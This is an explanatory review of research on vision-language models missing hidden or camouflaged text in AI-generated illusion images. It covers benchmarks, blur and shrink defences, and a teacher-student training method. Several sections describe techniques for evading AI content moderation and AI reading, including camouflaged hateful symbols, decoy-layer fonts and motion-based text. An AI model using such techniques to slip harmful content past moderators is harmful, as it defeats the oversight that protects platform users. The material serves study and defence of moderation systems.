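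Q16 has the best scores for hidden content, but it probably wasn't detecting much of it. In an appendix, Qu and colleagues report that Q16 flagged 17% of harmless illusions, which hid digits, not far below its 21% and 25% for the hateful ones. GPT-4V flagged 10% of the harmless illusions and about 1% of the hateful ones. A model could produce numbers like these by reacting to something in the surface scene, such as a fire or a ruined building. LLaVA-Next flagged 9% of the harmless illusions, and every other model flagged 3% or fewer.

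The researchers reported the weaknesses to the companies concerned. *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (2025) also found a gap between people and models. It introduced *CamHarmTI*, a benchmark of more than 4,500 posts with camouflaged harmful content. The 100 people tested recognised the content with over 95% accuracy, while the 12 VLMs often failed.

### Hidden digits and step-by-step instructions

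A model that answers a yes-or-no question wrongly may, for example, have read a slur without classing it as hateful, or detected a symbol but avoided naming it. Qu and colleagues therefore asked open-ended questions about what each image contained and added 260 illusions that hid digits from 0 to 9. A model needs no knowledge of extremist symbols to read a digit, and a safety-trained model has no reason to avoid mentioning the digit.

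Gemini 2 had the best score for digits, identifying 9.5% of them. GPT-4o identified 7.4% of the digits, 5.6% of the hateful text and 6.5% of the symbols. Qwen-VL got nothing right in any group. A language model, Llama 3.1, marked the answers, and its marking was right at least 94% of the time in samples the researchers checked by hand. When Qu and colleagues asked GPT-4o about the hidden pattern in one picture, it described a damaged building and missed a misogynist symbol that was plain to the human eye. So the models were mostly failing to detect the pattern, whether or not they would have understood its meaning.

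The researchers also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which instructs a model to work through a problem in steps. They told each VLM to blur the image, shrink it, increase the contrast, look for an emerging pattern and only then answer. Seven of the nine VLMs did worse on both text and symbols than with the direct questions. GPT-4o fell to 0.4% on each.

LLaVA-Next improved to 10.2% for text and 9.0% for symbols, the best VLM results for hidden hate in the main test. But it also flagged 9% of the harmless digit pictures, so it may just have been flagging more images overall.

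This probably fails because telling a model to blur an image only adds text to the conversation. The encoder still receives the sharp original.

### What the encoder keeps

Qu and colleagues trace the problem to the image encoder. All the open-source models that they tested use the same general design, a vision transformer, and many use the encoder from CLIP. CLIP learned from 400 million pictures with captions. Its training adjusted the list of numbers for each picture, called an embedding, to resemble the embedding of its caption. The usual measure of resemblance between a picture's embedding a and a text's embedding b is their cosine similarity:

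cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common.

To find out what CLIP's embeddings captured, the researchers plotted the embeddings of the hateful illusions on a two-dimensional map that places similar images close together. The images clustered by scene, regardless of their hidden messages. Their embeddings also had higher cosine similarity to the descriptions of their scenes than to the hidden messages.

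The researchers also mapped which patches of an image received the most attention for a given word. The maps highlighted the right patches for "truck" and "red bricks", but not for "female symbol" in an image that hid one. These maps cover a handful of examples, though Tu and colleagues later measured a similar bias towards the background.

Qu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training explains this. Captions usually describe the most obvious thing in a picture, so the training does little to make the encoder preserve a second, fainter picture. Most of the training images also date from before 2021, when AI-generated illusions were not yet popular. CLIP also produces one fixed embedding for each image, whereas a person can look again and attend to something else.

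The explanation is plausible, but the evidence shows only that the surface scene dominates the embedding. The embedding could still contain the hidden message, and later work suggests that it does in part. Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, left CLIP unchanged and trained a small add-on to interpret its embeddings of the original images. The add-on reached 79.5% balanced accuracy at telling hateful illusions from ones that hid digits. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful images flagged and the share of harmless images passed, and guessing gives 50%. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* reports that the encoder in a 2026 model clearly captures the presence of hidden text but only weakly captures which characters it contains.

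Qu and colleagues' account therefore needs some adjustment, because the encoder weakens the message without erasing it, and the rest of the system makes little use of what remains. The account is also an inference for GPT-4o and Gemini, because the researchers could examine only open encoders.

### Blurring the image before review

If fine detail masks the message, removing the detail before the image reaches the model should help. Qu and colleagues tested a dozen ways of preprocessing the images, including blurring, shrinking, changing the contrast, tracing edges and several combinations. A Gaussian blur followed by histogram equalisation worked best.

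The blur removes the roof tiles and leaves, but the result can be a murky picture in which the hidden letters are only slightly darker or lighter than their surroundings. Histogram equalisation spreads the brightness values over the whole available range. For a pixel with brightness r, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), the rule is:

new brightness = 255 × (share of pixels with brightness r or lower)

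Suppose a blurred image contains only values from 110 to 140, and a faint grey letter fills the darkest tenth of the pixels. The letter's pixels end up between 0 and about 25, which makes it nearly black, while the brightest pixels in the image move to 255.

With this treatment, GPT-4o's detection rate rose from 3% to 70%, and Q16's from 21% to 82%. GPT-4o needed no retraining, and neither did Qwen3-VL-8B in the study by Tu and colleagues. Gemini 2 and LLaVA-Next gained less, reaching 41% and 14%, while Omni, SafeSearch and Microsoft's Image Moderation stayed at 2% or below.

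The order of the two steps mattered. When the researchers equalised first and blurred afterwards, GPT-4o reached 52%, no better than with a blur alone, and Q16 reached only 26%. Equalising a sharp image probably boosts the detail along with the message, and the blur then removes much of the added contrast.

### Retraining a classifier

Qu and colleagues also trained a classifier specifically for illusions. They combined the hateful illusions with about 1,500 harmless ones, which hid digits, objects such as apples and chairs, or the words for them. They set aside a fifth of the images for testing. Accuracy did not exceed 63.7% when training left CLIP unchanged, but the best method, prompt learning, reached 93.8% when training could also change CLIP. Prompt learning replaces written descriptions of the two classes with lists of numbers that training adjusts, and assigns each image to the class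 it resembles more.

The gain from changing CLIP suggests that the encoder was a large part of the problem. But the paper describes simply dividing the images into training and test sets, so the same messages and scenes probably appeared in both. A classifier could then do well by learning those 62 messages. Qu and colleagues also warn that the dataset may be too small to train a classifier without overfitting, which means learning quirks of the examples that don't hold elsewhere.

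### False alarms

Qu and colleagues did not test either defence, blurring or equalisation, on ordinary images. They reported only how many hateful illusions the models caught, so a model that answered yes to every blurred picture would have scored 100%. Their check with harmless digit illusions does not provide the missing false-alarm rate, because it appears to have used unblurred images.

About half of the images used to test the retrained classifier were harmless. Judging by its published scores, it flagged around 7% of these and caught 95% of the hateful ones. But the harmless images were all illusions too, whereas nearly everything people upload to a platform is an ordinary photograph, screenshot or drawing.

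When the target is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose one upload in 10,000 is a hateful illusion, and the classifier catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 7% of everything else. Among a million uploads, it would flag 95 of the 100 hateful illusions and about 70,000 harmless images. Its false-alarm rate on ordinary pictures could be much lower, since most contain no large hidden pattern. But even a rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 false alarms, or roughly 11 for every correct flag. That might be tolerable if a person then checked a blurred copy of each flagged image, but it would be a poor basis for automatic removal.

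Blurring could also create false alarms. In 2023 Cauberghs asked how people, let alone machines, would tell a deliberate message from pareidolia, the tendency to see faces and other familiar shapes in random patterns. For example, a suspicious reviewer could mistake the dark blobs in a blurred photograph of a crowd for a hidden message.

Chen and Soydaner measured part of this problem, using the same hateful illusions and harmless ones with hidden digits. They applied single filters, including a blur, and used an untrained CLIP-based system to compare the results with known messages. No filter exceeded about 60% balanced accuracy, and several exposed more of the hidden hate but also produced more false alarms. GPT-4o is far more capable than CLIP, so these results don't show how it would do with blurred images, but they are a good reason not to judge a filter by its catch rate alone.

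Their own system looks at seven versions of each image. Besides the original, these include a smoothed copy, one with stronger contrast, one with traced edges and three that separate a foreground shape from its background. It prepares the same seven versions of every known slur and symbol in a library, and scores how well an image x matches library entry j:

S_j(x) = τ · Σ α_k(x) · cos(z_k, z_jk)

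Here z_k is the embedding of version k of the image, and z_jk is the embedding of the matching version of the library entry. The weight α_k(x) sets how much version k counts for this image, and τ is a scaling factor. A separate trained component classifies the image as harmful or harmless.

This system reached 93.2% balanced accuracy, flagging 95.9% of the hateful illusions and passing 90.6% of the harmless ones. With all seven versions weighted equally, it reached 89.1%, compared with 79.5% for the original image alone. Most of the gain therefore came from using several versions, and weighting them unequally added only about four points. That margin is modest, given that the full system's score had a standard deviation of 3.1 points over three runs.

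The library lets a moderator see which known symbol the system matched and add new ones without retraining it. But the system can't identify a slogan that nobody has added, and it performed worse on families of symbols that were absent from training. It also wrongly flagged about one in ten of the harmless images. Those were again all illusions, so its false-alarm rate on ordinary photographs is unknown too.

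## HC-Bench: whether shrinking an image lets a model see it

Blurring an image and stretching its contrast helped GPT-4o find hidden hate, and downscaling is simpler still. In *SemVink*, a paper for the EMNLP conference on language processing, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) reported that models that found nothing in the original images read nearly everything in small copies. In October 2026 another team tried newer models on half of the same images, and the best read about a third of the hidden words. The two results lead to very different advice about using shrinking as a defence.

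### The original test

Li and colleagues built HC-Bench, a benchmark of 112 images made with Stable Diffusion and QR Code Monster. Half hide words, 28 in the Latin alphabet and 28 in Chinese characters and other scripts. The other half hide objects from seven classes, such as faces, animals and vehicles. Both halves include common content (a dog, a bed) and rare content (the word "Wyvern", Cologne Cathedral).

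The researchers first asked 11 VLMs what the image contained. If a model failed, they asked again and named the answer, for example by asking whether the word "POLO" was in the image. They also tried telling the models to adjust the contrast and zoom, and showing them solved examples. People checked the replies, requiring an exact match for hidden words but accepting the general category for objects, so "face" was correct no matter whose face it was.

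On the original images, no model scored above 5.4% on either half when asked directly. Naming the answer raised the best score only to 10.7%, and six of the 11 models got nothing right under any of these conditions. When the researchers reduced the images to between 32 and 128 pixels, every model scored between 91% and 100% on each half.

The choice of 32 to 128 pixels is based on a single image, which hid the words "New York". All five models tested could read the words in that range, and none could at larger sizes. Changing the image's brightness and contrast didn't help any of them. This fits the finding by Qu and colleagues that equalising the contrast worked far better after a blur.

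Li and colleagues blame repetition in the encoder's output. An original image produced about 1,000 near-identical visual tokens, compared with about 10 for a small copy, and they argue that the repeats obscure the hidden pattern. But many models produce fewer tokens overall for a smaller image, so some of that drop would occur even if the proportion of repeated tokens stayed the same.

### Filtering instead of shrinking

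*Illusory VQA* (2024) tested a low-pass filter, which blurs the image but keeps its original size. Its pictures hide digits, clothing or animals, and a model has to say which of ten classes it sees. The filter helped all the models except LLaVA and Kosmos-2. But in another set of results, apparently from models that had extra training on such pictures, the filter raised LLaVA's accuracy on hidden animals from 33% to 88% and lowered CLIP's from 94% to 89%. Once a model has learned to find the pattern, blurring the image may hurt more than it helps.

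*When MLLMs miss what humans read*, the source of the 2026 HC-Bench results, also tested newer models on the *Illusory VQA* pictures. It measured word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the correct answer, so a wordy wrong answer can score above 100%. With the filter, GPT-6 Astra's rate fell from 120% to 65%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 190% to 70%. All five untrained models improved but still made many mistakes.

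### The rerun

The HC-Bench rerun differed from the original test in several ways.

| | Li and colleagues | *When MLLMs miss what humans read* |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 56 with text, 56 with objects | The 56 with text |
| Models | 11, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 off-the-shelf models, including Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra |
| Reduced size | 32–128 pixels | One-eighth of the original width and height, or 40 × 40 pixels |
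| Question | Direct, then a hint that named the answer | Not stated |
| Scoring | By hand, exact match for words | Not stated |
| Text read in the originals | 0–2% (direct question) | 2–5% |
| Text read in the small copies | 91–100% | 9–34% |
| Text read by people | Not reported | 36% |

Differences between the models probably don't explain the gap between the two studies' results. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 100% in the first study, while its successor, Qwen3.5-9B, scored at most 27% in the second, and newer models should not be worse at reading letters in a small picture. But the studies had no models in common, so nobody has ruled this explanation out directly.

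Leaving out the objects doesn't explain the gap either, because the first study's scores for text alone were just as high.

Size may account for some of it. One-eighth of an HC-Bench image is roughly 64 to 180 pixels, which mostly overlaps with the original range, and 40 pixels is well inside it. But *SemVink* gives only a range, and doesn't specify whether each image was tested at one fixed size or given several attempts. Several attempts can make a large difference. In *ControlTrace*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about seven processed versions of each image in a different set. At least one of the seven answers was right for 43% of the hidden words, but the most common answer was right for only 23%. A moderator doesn't know the right answer in advance, so only the 23% figure resembles real use.

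The hint is another possibility. In the first study, a model could apparently pass by agreeing that the named word was there, and HC-Bench has no images without hidden content to catch a model that agrees with everything. But the same hints helped very little with the original images, so the models were not agreeing indiscriminately. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the scores for small copies include hinted answers.

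Chen and Soydaner say they followed the published questions and scoring rules when they tested their seven-view method on HC-Bench. They report that it did substantially better than shrinking the images did with the same model. If shrinking had scored above 90%, it would have left little room for improvement, so following the published rules does not seem to be enough to reproduce the original result.

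The best clue is the human score: two people, working separately and free to squint, read an average of only 36% of the hidden words. Two readers is a very small sample, and their scores may partly reflect which scripts and rare words they knew. Still, it is hard to see why o4-mini would read every word exactly when people missed most of them, unless the first study's procedure was more lenient than its description suggests.

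Results from other images also suggest that the original scores are high. Liu and colleagues made 6,000 test images with weak, medium or strong hidden patterns. Given copies shrunk to 40 pixels, Qwen2.5-VL-7B read 9% of the weak words, 69% of the medium ones and 83% of the strong ones. HC-Bench's patterns are between weak and medium in strength. Half of the words in this test were invented, which probably lowered the scores, because models partly guess familiar words from incomplete letters. When the researchers scrambled the letters of real words, accuracy after shrinking fell by 35 percentage points.

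The papers therefore don't show how much of the gap comes from size, hints or scoring. Finding out would require running one model under both procedures. Shrinking helped all five off-the-shelf models in the rerun, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 34% was close to the human score, though not necessarily on the same images. The comparison with people matters for moderation because a hidden slur that people can't read does less harm. But 91% to 100% is probably best treated as what shrinking can achieve under favourable conditions.

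Shrinking works less well for shapes than for words. In the test by Liu and colleagues, 40-pixel copies revealed 83% of strongly hidden words but only 37% of equally strong outlines of objects, and 3% of weak outlines. Their method trains a small network to reconstruct the black-and-white template behind a picture, then shows the reconstruction to a VLM. It identified 45% of the weak outlines and added only about 5% to the processing time. However, moderators rarely know which tool made a picture, and when the pictures came from a different QR add-on, the method identified just 5% of the outlines, compared with 23% for the filtered and shrunken copies that Tu and colleagues devised.

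### Why a reviewer can't shrink everything

Shrinking an image removes small print along with fine details such as roof tiles and leaves. So a reviewer who saw only the small copy might catch a large hidden slur but miss the same word in an ordinary caption.

Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, measured how small text can be before current models can no longer read it. They gave seven models a test like an optician's chart, with random five-character codes in ten sizes on plain grey backgrounds of four sizes. A red ring marked each code, so it was easy to find. They defined the readable size as the height of capital letters at which a model read half of the codes exactly right.

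On the smallest background, 1,024 pixels wide, every model could read capitals 6 pixels tall. Larger images required larger letters, because most services shrink big images before the model processes them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed capitals 4.2 pixels tall on the smallest background and 12 pixels tall on the largest, which was 8,000 pixels wide. To check that shrinking was the cause, Vohra and Xu applied an older, stricter Claude size limit, which makes the largest images 1.74 times smaller per side than the current limit does. If shrinking was the cause, the smallest readable letter height should grow by the same factor. On the largest background, it grew by a factor of 1.73 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.78 for Sonnet.

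The services' default rules differ a good deal. A token here usually covers a square of about 30 pixels per side.

| Service | Default rule | What the model gets from a 4000 × 3000 photo | Predicted readable size on a 7680 × 4320 photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | At most 2,576 pixels on the long side and 4,784 tokens | 2212 × 1659 | 11–13 pixels |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.8 Flash | At most 1,120 tokens | About 2,300 pixels on the long side (estimated) | 13 pixels |
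| GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol | Full size, but rejects images above 30,000 patches | 4000 × 3000 | Rejected |
| Qwen3.8-27B | At most 16,384 tokens | 4000 × 3008 | 10 pixels |

Ordinary resizing therefore stays far above the 32 to 128 pixels that revealed hidden words.

Deliberately shrinking a picture from 1,024 pixels wide to 128 goes much further, making everything in it eight times smaller. If Sonnet still needs capitals about 4.2 pixels tall, they would have to be about 34 pixels tall in the original. Letters 16 pixels tall, which Vohra and Xu treat as small but normal text, would shrink to 2 pixels, too few to preserve their strokes under the sampling limit. In a photo 4,000 pixels wide shrunk to the same 128, those letters would be about half a pixel tall.

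The usual remedy for lost detail is to cut an image into tiles, which has the opposite effect to shrinking it. Vohra and Xu asked models 601 questions about small objects in large photos. Sending each photo as an overview plus up to nine overlapping tiles raised accuracy by 11 to 15 percentage points for the Claude and Gemini models. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy rose from 51% to 84%, mainly because OpenAI no longer rejected the largest photos. But tiling is unlikely to reveal a hidden word that fills the picture. Each tile would show part of a letter with the masking texture intact, and the overview, at up to 2,576 pixels wide, would probably keep much of that texture too.

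Zooming can help a model even when it adds no information. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 2,753 wrong answers from three open models that became right after zooming in. In one test, the models first saw a reduced copy of the image with one-seventeenth of the pixels, or about a quarter of the original width and height. Enlarging the relevant part of that copy, without going back to the original, fixed 47% to 73% of the errors, while enlarging a random part fixed 1% to 3%. The models often had the pixels they needed but could use them only when they were spread over more tokens.

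Small text was the main exception. About half of the text errors required pixels from the original to correct, compared with 23% of errors in one of the object tests. Even when Ge and colleagues tried a range of magnifications, 27% to 35% of the text errors could not be corrected without the original. Shrinking an image from 1,024 to 64 pixels on each side leaves one pixel for every 256 in the original, so enlarging it afterwards would recover very little.

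In the rerun of HC-Bench, software enlarged the reduced copies to about 256 by 256 pixels before they reached the encoder. The models still did better with these copies than with the originals, which suggests that losing fine detail helped, regardless of the final image size. A reviewer has to look at both the original and a reduced copy, because fine detail makes small print readable but obscures hidden words.

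A model may also give no sign that it has lost detail. Vohra and Xu looked at questions that a model answered correctly from tiles but incorrectly from the whole photo. The Gemini models' wrong answers were confident in 43% to 48% of these cases, and the Claude models' in 5% to 9%. How much to trust a reviewer's confident report that a picture contains no small print therefore depends on the model.

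### Fonts for people who don't want machines to read

Some people want to keep this gap between human and machine reading. In July 2026 Eric Lu, founder of the font company Mixfont, announced Ghost Font in a post quoted in Creative Bloq's *This optical illusion font was created to baffle AI*. Despite its name, Ghost Font is a short animation. According to Popular Science, the dots that form the letters drift up the screen while the surrounding dots drift down. People can read the words from this motion, but the words disappear in any single frame, and VLMs commonly process a video as separate frames. Each file also contains a still decoy phrase, "written in Ghost Font", which a model can mistake for the whole message.

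Lu said that neither Claude Fable nor GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra could decipher it, but Fast Company Middle East reported that users soon found ways to prompt chatbots to read it.

Decoy Font, a hybrid image made of text, followed within days. Thin, sharp outlines spell one message and soft, dark shapes spell another. Dezeen's *Decoy Font protects messages from being read by AI* (2026) describes an example in which people see "sleep early", while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 both returned "binge shows". Lu told Dezeen that models might read it easily within a few months.

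In *Decoy Font*, a Hacker News thread begun by ray__, one user reported that GPT, Claude and Gemini at first read only the decoy, the message meant for machines. When the user told them there was a second, hidden text, GPT-5.6 found it, Gemini found part of it and Claude still couldn't see it. Another user found that Gemma E4B, a small Google model, read the sharp outlines until the image shrank to 150 by 150 pixels, and then read the other message. Some people in the thread could also see only the decoy until they squinted. Commenters pointed out that the font protects only pictures of text, because software can read the underlying characters on a web page directly.

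These are single attempts, and Lu's published examples are also few. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) tested models more systematically, showing them 300 Decoy Font images at 512 and 64 pixels. According to its subtitle, VLMs "read only one of two legible typographic layers". So a model can still miss the hidden layer if nobody has warned it, though a hint or a smaller copy may be enough to reveal it.

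*AIRRI* (2026) applies the same idea to teaching materials. It turns an instructor's text into an image, then alters the lettering and the picture and adds adversarial perturbations, so that students can read it but AI tools struggle. This kind of protection can also make reading harder for people. Popular Science notes that Ghost Font is tiring to watch and probably useless for anyone with a visual disability.

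Lu has also suggested both ideas for CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to tell people from bots. A visitor would type the word hidden in a picture or in moving dots. The still version looks weak, because a bot can shrink a picture as easily as a person can squint, and it can usually try again after a mistake. In the test by Liu and colleagues, a fairly small open model read 83% of strongly hidden words from shrunken pictures. Fainter words would stop more bots but also more people, and the two readers in the HC-Bench rerun already failed on almost two-thirds of the words they saw.

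## SquintBench: hidden text in a working moderation pipeline

People read only about a third of the hidden words in HC-Bench, according to *When MLLMs miss what humans read*, so a model that fails there may be missing text that most viewers would miss too. The paper introduces SquintBench, a set of 1,076 images that Chen Peng and colleagues at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and Anti-Cheat Expert, Tencent's game-security business, collected from a working moderation system. The researchers describe the hidden text in these images as almost effortless for a person to read. On SquintBench, Claude Opus 5 scored 22.3 out of 100, Gemini 3.1 Pro 18.2 and GPT-6 Astra 8.3.

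Most of the images are profile photos, in styles from anime to neon street scenes. The hidden text is typically a web address, contact details or a slogan. One picture includes an address for viewers to look up in their browser, and another includes the number of a chat group. Apps usually show profile photos as small icons, so other users may by default see the size that reveals the text, while the moderation model gets the larger file.

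The scores are ANLS, or average normalised Levenshtein similarity. For one piece of text:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer text)

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. A model that gets one character wrong in a ten-character address scores 0.9, or 90 on a scale of 100. In the standard version, a transcription that is at least half wrong scores 0. Peng and colleagues ignored line order. Their annotators transcribed visible text along with the hidden text, so some of the models' points may come from visible captions.

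### Scores on smaller copies

The researchers also replaced each image with a reduced copy.

| Model | Original | One-eighth of the width and height | 40 × 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 27.9 | 44.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 | 34.4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5 | 38.2 | 68.6 |

A typical original was about 640 by 640 pixels, judging by its token count, so a one-eighth copy would be about 80 by 80. The software enlarged both the one-eighth copies and the 40-pixel copies to about 256 by 256 pixels before encoding them. The 40-pixel copies therefore probably worked better for Gemini and the Qwen models because they had lost more fine detail.

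Shrinking the images did not help Claude or GPT-6 Astra. This may be partly because most of the published examples are in Chinese. *VACoT* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested many models on a similar collection of difficult text and credited Chinese-specific training for the strong results of the Qwen and Doubao models. The ranking in the table may therefore partly reflect how well each model reads blurry Chinese.

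GPT-6 Astra had the lowest score of the three models, but it may also have been the least misleading. For 561 of the 1,076 original images, it replied that it couldn't read the text or view the image. Claude and Gemini never gave that reply for the originals, but they returned an empty answer for 437 and 445 of them respectively. A platform can send an image to a human moderator when the model reports that it can't read it, whereas an empty answer looks the same as the answer for a clean image. However, GPT-6 Astra also transcribed the text wrongly enough to score zero on another 365 images.

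### Images selected because a model failed

SquintBench consists of real cases in which people could read the hidden text but the platform's reviewing model reported none. Selecting these failures makes other models more likely to score low too. Bowman (2021) pointed out in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that if a language model makes any mistakes at all, someone can build a test from them on which it scores zero. Any sufficiently similar model would also do badly on that test, whatever its general ability. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) measured this effect. When researchers used one model to filter out easy test questions, all the models' scores fell, usually most for the model used as the filter.

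So Claude's 22.3 is not an estimate of how much hidden text it would read in ordinary traffic, and the benchmark doesn't show how common such images are. Choosing images that the model failed to read at full size may also exaggerate the benefit of shrinking, because those images have more room to improve in another view. Even so, a platform's problem is the images its model misses, and SquintBench shows what those look like for at least one system.

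The selection was stricter for AdvOCR, Xu and colleagues' 100-question test. They started with 1,241 images from manually reviewed failures and well-known online examples, then removed those that both Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GPT-5 could read. They chose from the roughly 200 that remained and worded the questions to make GPT-5 fail. GPT-5 got 17% right on its first attempt, and Claude Sonnet 4 got 3%.

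Peng and colleagues tested newer models on AdvOCR, and the models read 4% to 11% of the originals and up to 56% of the reduced copies. Every published score is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests that the test used only 27 images, in which case each image is worth almost four points. *ImpText* (2026) covers a wider range of tricks, including stretched letters and text implied by context, and the best commercial model it tested scored 35.8%.

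### What the encoder registers

To find out how far hidden text gets into a model, Peng and colleagues used QR Code Monster to make a second set of pictures, SquintCtrl. They kept the black-and-white templates, so they knew exactly which patches each character covered.

One part of SquintCtrl has 500 pairs of pictures, one of each pair with hidden text and one without. The researchers made the text-free pictures with the same add-on and an all-black template. Otherwise a classifier could have scored well by detecting traces of the add-on. (When they left out this precaution, the scores rose by up to 0.03.)

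SquintBench ran the pictures through Qwen3.5-9B and, at five depths in the encoder, averaged the encoder's numbers over all the patches in each picture. It then fitted a simple classifier to the averages at each depth. The classifier multiplies each average by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Because the classifier is so simple, it can succeed only if the encoder's output already contains the information in a fairly direct form.

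SquintBench reports its results as AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the classifier gives a random picture with text a higher score than a random picture without it. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUC depends only on ranking, so a moderator can't use it to set the cut-off or estimate how many false alarms to expect.

The AUC for detecting the presence of text was between 0.96 and 0.98 at all five depths, and it fell to about 0.5 when the researchers shuffled the labels as a check. So the model's encoder separates pictures with hidden text from pictures without it almost perfectly, even though the model scores only 26.5 on SquintBench. However, the text-free pictures had no hidden pattern of any kind, so the classifier may have detected any large pattern, such as a spiral, rather than writing in particular. Even that might be useful to a platform,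 which could send flagged pictures for a second look, but the study did not test this on ordinary photographs.

Identifying the characters was much harder. In another part of SquintCtrl, each picture hides two or three characters from a set of ten, either Chinese characters or Latin letters. The classifier had to tell whether a given character was present. Its AUC peaked at 0.72 for Chinese characters and 0.61 for Latin letters.

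The researchers then averaged only the patches that the characters covered. The mean AUC over the five depths rose from 0.68 to 0.80 for Chinese and from 0.58 to 0.66 for Latin. Averaging the same number of random patches gave no improvement. Part of the difficulty is therefore that the relevant patches get lost among the others, which Peng and colleagues call a major bottleneck. But even when the location of a Latin letter is supplied, an AUC of 0.66 is far below what reading it would require.

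### Fine detail, token count or contrast

Shrinking an image removes fine detail, which could have been masking the letters. It usually also reduces the number of visual tokens, which could help if a long sequence dilutes the model's attention, much as Li and colleagues proposed for HC-Bench. A third possibility is that the hidden letters have too little contrast. Peng and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by changing the SquintBench images in different ways and giving them to the untrained Qwen3.5-9B.

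| Change | Visual tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 400 | 26.4 |
| Blur, at the best strength tried | About 400 | About 40 |
| Fewer tokens | 64 | 29.2 |
| Fewer tokens and a stronger blur | 64 | 67.0 |
| More local contrast | About 400 | 25.9 |
| Smoothing that preserves edges | About 400 | 32.2 |
| Only three levels of brightness | About 400 | 37.2 |
| Middle frequencies removed | About 400 | 11.2 |

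Blurring the image at full size leaves the number of tokens unchanged, and every blur strength tested raised the score by 5 to 14 points, so fine detail does interfere with reading. Removing the middle frequencies lowered the score by 15 points, which suggests that the model was using strokes in that range to read what it could.

The role of token count is less clear. Cutting the tokens to 64 added only about three points, but a blur at 64 tokens reached 67, while the best blur at 400 tokens reached only about 40. If fine detail were the whole explanation, a good blur should have worked about as well at either length.

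Peng and colleagues conclude that fine detail is a major cause and that token count may contribute. They acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate the two, because the step that reduces the tokens also changes the frequencies. Their figures are consistent with token count mattering quite a lot once the detail has gone. The experiment also doesn't address the possibility that, with 64 tokens, the model has to combine less of the picture to recognise each letter because the letter spans fewer patches.

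Contrast looks like the weakest of the three explanations. Increasing local contrast did nothing, and the changes that helped more also flattened texture. Xu and colleagues found that adjusting brightness, contrast or sharpness made almost no difference, and dropped those tools from their system. Qu and colleagues found that equalising the contrast did help when it followed a blur, but the SquintBench tests did not include that combination.

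### Training a model to read the original

If a reduced copy helps, a platform can add one to each review. Peng and colleagues wanted a model that wouldn't need it. Their method, Squint OPSD, uses two copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a teacher that never changes and a student that learns. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The student receives only the original image and writes a transcription, which may be wrong.
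2. The teacher receives the original, a one-eighth copy and the correct answer. It goes through the student's transcription one token at a time and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token.
3. The student assigns its own probabilities at the same points, still with only the original image.
4. The software measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities and adjusts the student to reduce it.

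The difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the teacher's distribution, Q is the student's and M is the average of the two, then:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ · Σ P log(P/M) + ½ · Σ Q log(Q/M)

Suppose the teacher gives the letter O a probability of 90% and the digit 0 a probability of 10%, while the student gives each 50%. The averages are 70% for the letter and 30% for the digit, and the divergence is about 0.10. It would be 0 if the two distributions were identical and about 0.69, its maximum, if they had no candidates in common. Training adds up the divergence over all the tokens in the transcription. To save computation, the software compares only the 100 most likely tokens and groups the rest together.

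Ordinary fine-tuning would train the student only on the right answer, O. The teacher's probabilities also show that 0 is a reasonable mistake and W isn't. Because the training uses the student's own transcriptions, it corrects the kinds of errors the student makes.

The training set had 5,905 examples. More than 2,200 were generated pictures with hidden text, 1,267 had no text, and the rest were ordinary text-reading tasks and questions about images. None of the complete hidden strings appeared in SquintBench.

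| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | SquintBench | Diagram questions (AI2D) | Document questions (DocVQA) | Text reading (OCRBench, out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.5 | 86.7 | 95.9 | 879 |
| Untrained, with a one-eighth copy added | 59.0 | 52.4 | 95.4 | 834 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.5 | 85.5 | 64.7 | 722 |
| Reinforcement learning | 73.6 | 82.1 | 92.3 | 728 |
| Teacher and student | 88.6 | 85.3 | 93.0 | 833 |

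With the original images alone, the trained student scored 88.6, up from 26.5 before training. It also improved on pictures from other sources, reading 67% of the AdvOCR originals, up from 4%, and 45% of the hidden words in HC-Bench.

The training made the student somewhat worse at ordinary reading. Its score on documents fell from 95.9 to 93.0, which increased the shortfall from a perfect score by about 70%. That matters for a reviewer that also has to read plain captions and screenshots. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the document score far more, by 31 points.

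### Which parts of the training mattered

Peng and colleagues repeated the training with different information for the teacher.

| What the teacher received besides the original | Student's SquintBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.0 |
| The correct answer | 41.8 |
| The reduced copy | 54.7 |
| Both | 88.6 |
| The reduced copy and a wrong answer | 64.0 |
| The correct answer and a reduced copy of a different image | 78.6 |

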